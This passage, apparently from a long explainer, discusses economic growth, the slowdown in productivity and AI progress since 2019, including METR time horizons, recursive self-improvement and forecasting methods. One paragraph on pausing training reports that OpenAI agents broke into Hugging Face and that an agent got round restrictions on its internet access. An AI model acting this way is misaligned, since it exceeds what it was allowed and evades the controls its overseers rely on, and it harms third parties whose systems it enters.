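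Studies that don't rely on citations are more persuasive. One analysis of the wording of American patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines among cars, mobile phones, Japanese woodblock prints and recordings of forró, a Brazilian style of music. Some of these results may also be biased by where the data begin, because the first items in any collection have few predecessors to resemble. In the study of phones, every company's first products scored highest.

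Despite the decline in disruptiveness, highly disruptive patents became more common after 2008, especially in information technology. A study of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 found that the decline shrank to the level of noise once the study controlled for other changes. Wu and colleagues object that the steepest decline came before 1990 and that the study left out papers with fewer than ten references.

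In one result they list, the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, science still produces as many breakthroughs as it did sixty years ago, but with far more scientists. Research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense would have fallen, even though the supply of important discoveries had not run out.

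### Gains that arrive late

Solow joked in 1987 that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered him in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by looking at the spread of electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but seventeen years later electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to supply half, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

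David blamed the design of factories for the slow gains from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. The first owners to switch to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work, and one broken belt no longer stopped a whole floor. But this required new buildings and people who knew how to design them, and the old factories were still too useful to tear down.

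Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into a theory of measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm buys computers and has ten workers spend a year reorganising the business, so output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity because they do not count the new organisation as output. Later, the same 100 workers produce 120 units. The statistics then overstate the improvement, because part of the gain is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment. Measured productivity first falls below true productivity and then rises above it, in the shape of a J.

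Nobody records how much firms invest in reorganising themselves, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from stock-market values. After including the unrecorded investment that went with computers and software, they estimated that TFP in 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. This correction is substantial but far too small to remove the slowdown. Even if all of it had built up since the early 1970s, it would add only about a third of a percentage point a year to TFP growth, which by Gordon's figures fell by about one and a quarter points.

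The timing also only partly fits computers. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s, after a shorter delay than with electricity. David's account was therefore a good forecast for its time. But the revival lasted only about ten years, while Gordon's figures show fast growth for half a century after factories electrified. By 2019, computers had been in offices for decades, and it had become hard to distinguish the claim that their main benefits were still to come from the claim that the benefits were small.

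### Long waves

Some economists think that such delays recur regularly. In the 1920s, the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev studied prices, wages, interest rates and some output figures for Britain, France and the United States from the 1780s onwards. He saw waves of about fifty years in them. On this view, the slowdown after 1973 would be the downward half of a wave, and a recovery would follow.

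Carlota Perez supplied a mechanism in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). Investors pour money into a cheap new technology until a bubble forms and bursts. During this installation period, the gains go to a few industries and regions. After the crash, governments and firms adapt their rules and habits to the technology, and its benefits spread through the whole economy during the deployment period. Perez dates the start of each revolution by a single event.

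| Start | Event | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Richard Arkwright's water-powered cotton mill | 58 |
| 1829 | The *Rocket* steam locomotive | 46 |
| 1875 | Andrew Carnegie's steelworks | 33 |
| 1908 | Ford's Model T car | 63 |
| 1971 | Intel's microprocessor | – |

Perez's theory fits the mass-production boom after the Second World War well, but it fits computers badly. The benefits of computers should have spread after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, yet productivity growth in those years was among the slowest on record. She has replied that the turning point between the two periods has lasted unusually long, but a theory that lets any stage last as long as necessary makes no testable prediction about timing.

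The statistical evidence for regular waves is thin. Kondratiev had data for only about two and a half of them. His clearest waves were in prices, which peaked around the Napoleonic Wars, the early 1870s and the First World War, so wars may have caused much of the pattern. After 1945 prices rose almost without interruption, and the wave in them disappeared. Kondratiev also removed a trend from his data and smoothed the rest, which can create waves by itself. Eugen Slutsky, a colleague at Kondratiev's institute in Moscow, showed this in 1927 by adding up random numbers from a lottery and getting a curve that looked much like a business cycle.

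Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel later looked for the waves in output, and reported in 2010 that world output from 1870 to 2007 contained a wave of about 52 years. But only 2.6 such waves fit into that period, and two world wars and the Great Depression lie in the middle of it. Even if the waves were real, Perez's dates would not help a forecaster much. The gaps between her revolutions range from 33 to 63 years, so the one after the microprocessor could have begun as early as 2004 or might not begin until 2034.

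## Artificial intelligence since 2019 and theories of renewed acceleration

Jones's equations predict that growth fades when the supply of researchers stops keeping up with the difficulty of finding new ideas. Machines that did research could make up the shortfall, and AI models already write much of the code at some of the companies that develop them. If AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, the record of AI progress should show it. But that record covers only a few years, and its shape depends heavily on how progress is measured.

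### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It first times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives each model the same tasks. Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It calls this length the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

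In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects the 89-day figure, because METR's previous set of 170 tasks gave 109 days.

The journalist Timothy Lee lists some leading models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column of the table is derived from his figures.

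| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The doubling times get shorter, as they would on a hyperbola. But the last one is very uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time was about eight months if the true horizon was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66 hours.

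METR can find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if its set includes enough tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated how long the rest would take. It later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with this set of tasks.

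The same proportional increase in the time horizon is also easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which reanalyzes METR's tasks and 26 models, finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of this easy range lies between GPT-4 and o1, so the early doublings should have been quick. They were instead the slowest in the table, which makes the later speed-up harder to dismiss.

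The speed-up also does not seem to depend on exactly how long people took to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

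The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index. The best score on it has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that about five points on this index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. At 15 points a year, that horizon doubles every four months. The same progress is therefore a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential on METR's chart, so neither shape means much by itself. A change of pace is more informative, and both measures show one around 2024.

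AI probably did not cause that change by improving itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the amount of code its typical engineer added each day stayed constant until 2024 and began to climb only in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

### A jump on another test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, the best like-for-like score was 62.7%.

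Steady improvement in the models could produce this pattern. If the odds of success had multiplied by about 18 every three months, a score of 0.5% would have become 8% after three months, 62% after six and 97% after nine. But a forecaster in March who looked only at the scores would have seen almost no progress to extrapolate, much as planes had no effect on the Atlantic speed record until they could cross the ocean.

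ARC-AGI-3 scores are therefore weak evidence about whether AI progress as a whole jumped in 2026. Test scores bounded between 0% and 100% usually follow an S-curve. Epoch's index partly avoids this problem by combining many tests of different difficulty.

### When improvement feeds on itself

The idea that machines might improve themselves goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes a loop in which a company hands coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and speeds up the development of the one after it (Rodriguez).

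Whether each step really comes sooner depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. In the equation for ideas, growth equals θ × S / A^β. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort S rises in proportion to A. Then

growth rate of A = θ × A^(1 − β)

If β is below one, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and growth speeds up. If β is one, growth is exponential. If β is above one, growth slows even though the researchers keep getting better. In the table, the first doubling of A always takes 12 months.

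| Doubling | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6.9 months | 12 months | 4.3 years |
| Third | 4.0 months | 12 months | 18 years |
| Fourth | 2.3 months | 12 months | 79 years |

Bloom and colleagues estimated the value of 3.1 for the whole American economy, and the value of 0.2 follows from their figures for computer chips. With β at 0.2, all the doublings after the first would together take less than a year and a half, so something outside the equation would have to limit growth.

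Nobody knows which value suits AI software. Chips show that ideas can get harder to find slowly enough for the loop to accelerate. But the calculation also assumes that doubling A doubles useful research. That assumption fails for chips, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make its owner twice as good at designing chips.

Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. Thorstad, a philosopher, concludes that advocates of an intelligence explosion need to provide a measure of intelligence that both grows exponentially and explains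 why more intelligence should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI.

METR's time horizon is a plausible candidate for such a measure. It has grown exponentially for years, as required, but a model that can finish software tasks twice as long does not necessarily do twice as much research. If research effort rises with the square root of A, growth speeds up only when β is below one half.

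### An economy that builds its own workers

A second loop does not require β to be low. The fertility decline broke the link in Kremer's model between more output and more people. If machines could do everything people do, more output would again mean more workers and researchers.

Suppose machines do all the work, and their number grows by 10% a year. With β at 3, technology's growth rate settles at a third of that, or about 3.3% a year, and technology doubles in 21 years. Each machine can then produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines, so their number grows by 20% a year and technology by about 6.7%. The next doubling takes about 11 years. Total output now grows by roughly 27% a year, close to the 30% that economists call explosive. Ideas keep getting harder to find, but the workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

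Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when such a loop could occur in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their models, growth can accelerate without limit if machines take over every task in production and research, but a few tasks that machines cannot do may be enough to prevent it. Tom Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that AI could restore the link between output and the supply of ideas, and that explosive growth this century was therefore plausible.

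Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Economies can accumulate capital through investment, but they can't increase their population the same way. Once machines substitute for people, investment can increase every input, as in Roodman's small example, and output grows more than proportionally. They considered objections such as regulation, shortages of materials and tasks that are hard to automate, and found none decisive, but they still thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

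These arguments are much stronger as conditional claims than as forecasts. If machines can replace people in every task, including building and repairing machines, it is hard to see why growth would stay near 3% a year. Hanson's next growth mode would also require this. But models that write software do not meet the condition, because people still have to build the chip factories and power stations.

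### What holds the loop back

Automation speeds up a process only as much as the remaining steps allow. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

| Share of the work automated | AI is 10 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Thorstad uses the nine-tenths case from Aghion and colleagues to argue that one persistent bottleneck would be enough to slow an intelligence explosion. In recent work, Charles Jones calls tasks that cause such bottlenecks weak links. When machines make one task cheap, people spend less on it, and the tasks that remain slow or expensive come to make up most of total costs. Suppose AI did all the tasks that make up 2% of an economy's costs, perfectly and for free. If the other tasks stayed the same and nothing could replace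 them, output would rise by only about 2%. Jones therefore expects AI to speed up growth, but over decades.

The table also supports the opposing view, because going from 90% to 99% automation raises the possible speed-up from 10-fold to 100-fold. If automation spreads steadily, most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end. We would expect modest gains at 50% whether or not the last tasks prove hard to automate, so those gains are weak evidence against a later explosion.

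Computing power is the most immediate weak link in AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips that are expensive and in short supply. Suppose research effort equals the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the square root of computing power. Four times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips then do only twice as much research. In the table of doublings, the case with β at 0.2 would take more than five years to complete all its doublings instead of a little over two, and the loop would fade whenever β was above one half. If researchers and experiments cannot replace each other at all, adding researchers helps even less.

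A company can buy more chips, but part of the speed-up then comes from spending. New chips also need factories, minerals and electricity, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could supply these thousands of times more efficiently overnight. He adds that the problems themselves make ideas harder to find, so AI researchers will face the same difficulty as human ones.

These objections count more against forecasts of extreme growth than against forecasts of a brief acceleration. Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. A small fall in research productivity, repeated over many rounds of self-improvement, could well prevent that. But AI research could still go twice or even ten times as fast for a few years, which would be a sharp break with the trend.

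### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used those models to make the ratings. It also said it had seen no sustained acceleration on the scale of the threshold it had set, at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

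METR came to a less reassuring view after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

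The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic's progress would have sped up by only about a fifth without AI.

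The factor of 1.9 depends a good deal on how METR made the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

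A single large model may also have contributed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the index with a jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. After the jump, scores still rose about 1.63 times as fast as before. On this reading, the jump explains only part of the acceleration.

Even a real doubling of the pace would not show that the feedback loop sustains itself. METR compared one slope before October 2025 with one slope after it. As with English productivity around 1600, a change of slope could be a step to a new steady pace or the start of a continuing acceleration. A feedback loop with β below one would make the pace rise again as the models improve, and one year of data is too little to tell whether it will.

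METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration in the next twelve months and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, computing power or data. But it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of AI's effect on their productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its wording.

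The employees' answers could still be consistent with a doubling. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and did not change the other 45%, the work as a whole would go twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast. On those figures, further acceleration would have to come from automating the remaining work.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be true, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the central claim. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should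 they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the published version was "missing too much".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Short tasks and real research

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, has published more of its data. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives self-reported success rates for AI agents working on the company's own research tasks. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from fitting them with an S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses.

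| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at which agents succeed 50% of the time | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Length at which agents succeed 80% of the time | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last row is a long extrapolation because it uses only two figures for each month. But it agrees with Naam, who also arrived at 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting the company's more detailed data for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He gives about nine minutes for Google. A forecaster using Epoch's index and METR's chart would infer lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

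METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that could explain much of the gap. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score every task automatically, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. METR's human testers were also often unfamiliar with the material, and an expert might have finished up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as ten hours long could therefore take one hour for the researcher who would normally do it.

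A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Both sides can find support in the two horizons in the table. The length of task that agents complete with 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The length they complete with 80% success grew by only about a quarter. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Reliability matters a great deal if AI is to run the loop without people, because an agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time, and cannot recover from a failure, finishes the whole sequence 11% of the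 time.

The success rate also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Even so, the median OpenAI researcher in a survey said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If research output were proportional to headcount, this would imply a speed-up of about 1.7, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic and far below a factor of 12.

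METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

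Judgment about which research to pursue could be a weak link of the kind Jones describes. Companies train their models largely on problems with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was worth pursuing. As long as people have to choose the directions, they limit how fast the loop can run. But models have improved quickly at other tasks where they recently scored near zero, so their failure at judgment in 2026 is only modest evidence that they will keep failing at it over the next few years.

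The evidence best supports the conclusion that AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026, probably by less than a factor of three at the company METR studied most closely. It does not yet show whether the speed-up will be self-reinforcing.

### Deciding to slow down

Companies can also slow progress by choosing to pause training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. In late September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker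 Nvidia opposed it.

Competition limits how long one company will pause on its own, but a coordinated pause could affect the trend more than any technical bottleneck. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause leaves them about 8% below the trend, far too small a gap to detect in data as noisy as METR's. A one-year pause would leave them at an eighth of the trend level.

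## Forecasting a transformative technology from an uneven record

Anyone who extends METR's time horizons into the future has to decide where the trend begins. Over the next two years, the 196-day doubling time since 2019 would multiply the horizon of the leading AI models by 13, and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 would multiply it by nearly 300. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours. From that starting point, the slower rate would raise the horizon to about four weeks of full-time work, and the faster rate would raise it to about 20 months.

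Forecasters of world output must also choose how far back to look. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* charts the same data over two periods. The chart that starts in 1950 is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale and suggests that growth will stay steady, while the one that starts in 5000 BCE gets steeper and steeper. Recent data are more accurate and describe a world more like ours, but a short period will usually miss changes that happen only once in several centuries.

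### Looking for a break

A forecaster might shorten the window because the trend seems to have changed, but noise alone can make some date in a series look like a turning point. Suppose growth never changed, and someone tests 20 possible dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but it is still far above 5%.

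Statisticians can correct for the search for a break date. In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how large the biggest apparent break must be to count as statistically significant when the analyst has tried every date in the middle 70% of a long series. A change in a single coefficient must be about three standard errors from zero, instead of the usual two.

Roodman tested his equation at all 14 dates rather than picking one, fitting it each time only to earlier data. With that many dates, at least one would reach the 95th percentile by chance about half the time, so the high result for 1820 would mean little alone. But the results for 1870 and 1913 were also high, and three in a row would land above the 90th percentile by chance only about 1% of the time. Nineteenth-century growth therefore broke with his equation, although it might not break with a different one.

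The cleanest test of a proposed break in a trend uses data produced after the break was proposed. A forecaster who thinks AI progress sped up in 2024 can record one forecast at the old pace and one at the faster pace, then compare both with later results. The ratio between the two forecasts doubles every 163 days. METR's recent estimates are so imprecise that telling the forecasts apart would take roughly a year and require METR to use longer tasks.

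### Which past cases are similar?

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended in 1979 that forecasters check their reasoning about the details of a particular case (the inside view) against the statistics of a reference class of similar cases (the outside view). Roodman describes a reasonable inside view of this century in which population growth slows, poor countries have less catching up to do, and world output ends up growing by 2.5% a year or less. He offers his equation as an outside view to challenge that forecast, but doesn't claim that the equation should override it.

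But the same history supplies several reference classes.

| Similar cases | What happened | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Decades since 1900 in the richest countries | Income per person grew by about 2% a year | Steady growth |
| Doublings of world output since 10,000 BCE | Growth rate rose by about 40% per doubling, on average | Explosive growth |
| Changes of growth mode | Farming and industry each brought much faster growth | Another jump, at an unknown date |

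Even within one class, the forecast depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years imply a less than 2% chance of a jump per century. In Roodman's data, world output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as the farming era and output grows at 3% a year, the next jump would come around 2070. Hanson's similar calculation gave 1976 or 1996. There is no good way to choose between years and doublings, because only one era has been completed since farming began.

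*A note on historical economic growth*, from Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, considers how much would change if past growth came in steps instead of along a curve. It quotes Hanson's calculation that a new growth mode would be over in forty years even if the economy took two years to double and the mode lasted twenty doublings. On this view, growth in steps somewhat weakens the case for a future explosion in growth but doesn't defeat it, though the date of the explosion remains unknown.

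Growth of 30% a year would be far outside anything on record. Even China never sustained more than 10% while it was catching up with richer countries. But a lack of precedent cannot rule out explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that the same reasoning would have ruled out the 0.3% growth of 1400 and the 3% growth of 1900, both unprecedented in their time. Still, someone who had bet against unprecedented growth in every century since 10,000 BCE would have won far more often than they lost.

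When reference classes give different forecasts, it helps to ask what produced the growth pattern in each one and whether that condition still holds. Davidson points to the link between output and population. It broke around 1880 in rich countries, but AI that replaced workers could restore it. The doublings before 1880 are therefore a good guide if such AI is developed, but not otherwise. The forecaster still has to estimate how likely such AI is, but that question is more definite than whether this century resembles 1900 or 1800.

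Steady growth needs an explanation too. Davidson points out that in many models, growth stays constant only if some parameter has one exact value, as β had to equal one in the earlier example of AI software. With any other value, growth speeds up or fades. In 2020, the economist Pietro Peretto proposed an exception, a model in which new firms keep spreading research effort more thinly, at just the pace needed to hold growth steady. But his model implies that firms multiply faster than people, and that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Davidson gives a probability of about 75% to a different explanation, that a growing population and its growing number of researchers sustained modern growth. If so, growth should slow as population growth does.

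### Giving each model a weight

A forecaster who cannot choose between models can give each one a weight. Take four outcomes for world output 75 years from now:

- Collapse leaves output at a fifth of today's level.
- Stagnation means average growth of 0 to 2% a year.
- Steady growth means 2 to 4% a year.
- Explosion means 3% a year for 50 years and then 30% for 25, which takes output to about 3,100 times today's level.

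In the table, collapse has a weight of 5% and stagnation 35%, and any weight on explosion is subtracted from steady growth. The weights are only illustrative. Within the two ranges, every growth rate is equally likely.

| Weight on explosion | Weight on steady growth | Median output (today = 1) | Mean output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 59% | 5.7 | 38 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.9 | 315 |

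Giving an explosion a 10% weight raises the median by only about 5% but multiplies the mean by 46. The explosion then accounts for 98% of the mean, so the mean depends almost entirely on the details of the explosion, the least familiar outcome. If the explosion began ten years earlier, the mean would rise to about 3,200 and the median would stay the same.

Roodman similarly says that his random shocks typically "fatten the upper tail" of the distribution. Output can become infinite in his equation, so giving it any weight makes the mean infinite too.

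The mean is therefore a poor summary of such a forecast. A pension fund planning for a typical future can use the median, but a government deciding whether to prepare for explosive growth needs the 10% itself, which the median does not show.

Mixing models also changes what a forecast date means. Suppose someone gives 30% weight to a model whose median date for an explosion is 2047, and 70% to models in which it never happens. The chance of an explosion by 2047 is then 15%. The combined forecast has no median date, because the chance that an explosion ever happens is below one half.

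### A model that has already missed

Since 1960, world output has grown more slowly than Roodman's hyperbolic equation implies, which is a good reason to give the equation less weight. Suppose a forecaster starts with 30% on hyperbolic growth and 70% on steady growth, and judges the record since 1960 ten times as probable under steady growth. The odds on hyperbolic growth fall from 3:7 to 3:70, or a probability of about 4%. But anyone who had extended the steady growth of the centuries before 1700 would have made an even larger error about growth in the nineteenth century. Neither model fits the whole record if its constants are fixed in advance.

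One reader, on a forum page that reproduces Vox's newsletter about Roodman's work, argued that there was little to explain because ceasing to work is "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything".

Davidson adjusted the forecast to start from the actual growth rate, about 3.5% a year when he wrote, rather than the 7% that Roodman's equation predicts. He divided the past into periods in which output grew by 60% and recorded the factor by which the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To simulate the future, he repeatedly multiplied the current growth rate by a factor drawn at random from that list, with recent factors more likely to be drawn.

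A version without randomness shows why this delays the explosion. At 3.5% growth a year, output doubles in about 20 years. If each doubling raises the growth rate by 40%, the next six doublings take about 14, 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 years. Annual growth passes 30% after roughly 65 years.

| Chance that growth has passed 30% | Roodman's equation | Davidson's version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
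| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | Never |

The last entry is "never" because in 15% of Davidson's simulated futures, growth never becomes explosive. The early dates hardly change, since a few lucky draws are enough for growth to take off quickly, but the median is half a century later. Most of the delay comes from starting at the actual growth rate.

Giving old data less weight accounts for about ten years of the delay in the median. Davidson reduced an observation's weight by a tenth for each halving of world output as he went back in time, so 1820 counts about half as much as 2000, and 3000 BCE about a quarter as much. Reducing it by a fifth each time would delay the median by 46 years instead of ten, and reducing it by three-tenths would delay it by 190. He considers such steep discounts unreasonable because they make a forecast for the whole century depend mostly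 on the last 50 years. But someone who thinks the fertility decline changed growth permanently would want recent data to dominate, so choosing a discount, like choosing a window, means deciding how much of the older record should count.

This adjustment also does not account for the fertility decline. Davidson considers the dates reasonable only if the basic idea of accelerating growth is correct, so 2093 is not his own median forecast. He also thinks his version gives too much weight to recent slow growth and Roodman's too little, so a better estimate would fall between the two.

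### Why even 2% growth must end

Steady growth also leads to absurd results if it continues for long enough. At 2% a year, output doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

If the world economy grew 2% a year for 8,200 years, each atom in the Milky Way would have to support several economies the size of today's, according to Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*. He estimates that the galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and no one could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. The essay credits the argument to Hanson's blog. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's version, in which output doubles every 15 years and grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years.

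Energy use would reach its limit sooner. If it grows 2.3% a year, it increases about tenfold every century. At that rate, according to a calculation Karnofsky cites, people would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky acknowledges some readers' objection that creativity could keep improving life without using more material. Output measures value, and a better novel needs no more paper than a bad one, so output could in principle grow without more atoms. But the value obtained from each atom would have to keep doubling every 35 years for longer than cities have existed.

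The argument is strong against permanent steady growth but gives almost no indication of when growth will change. Growth could end in 2050 or in the year 9000 without exceeding the limit. If the end were equally likely to fall in any of the next 82 centuries, each century would have about a 1.2% chance.

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers readers who think the problem can wait a few thousand years. He expects far more people to live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, and thinks present actions might affect them. He also thinks that seeing two centuries of fast growth as a brief exception makes people more open to strange futures. These are reasons to care about the distant future and to doubt that growth of a few percent is normal, but they don't make a change this century more likely.

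Explosive growth would reach the same limits much sooner. Karnofsky estimates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years. Explosive growth would therefore also be temporary, and a forecast of it should include a later slowdown.

### Societies that left no record

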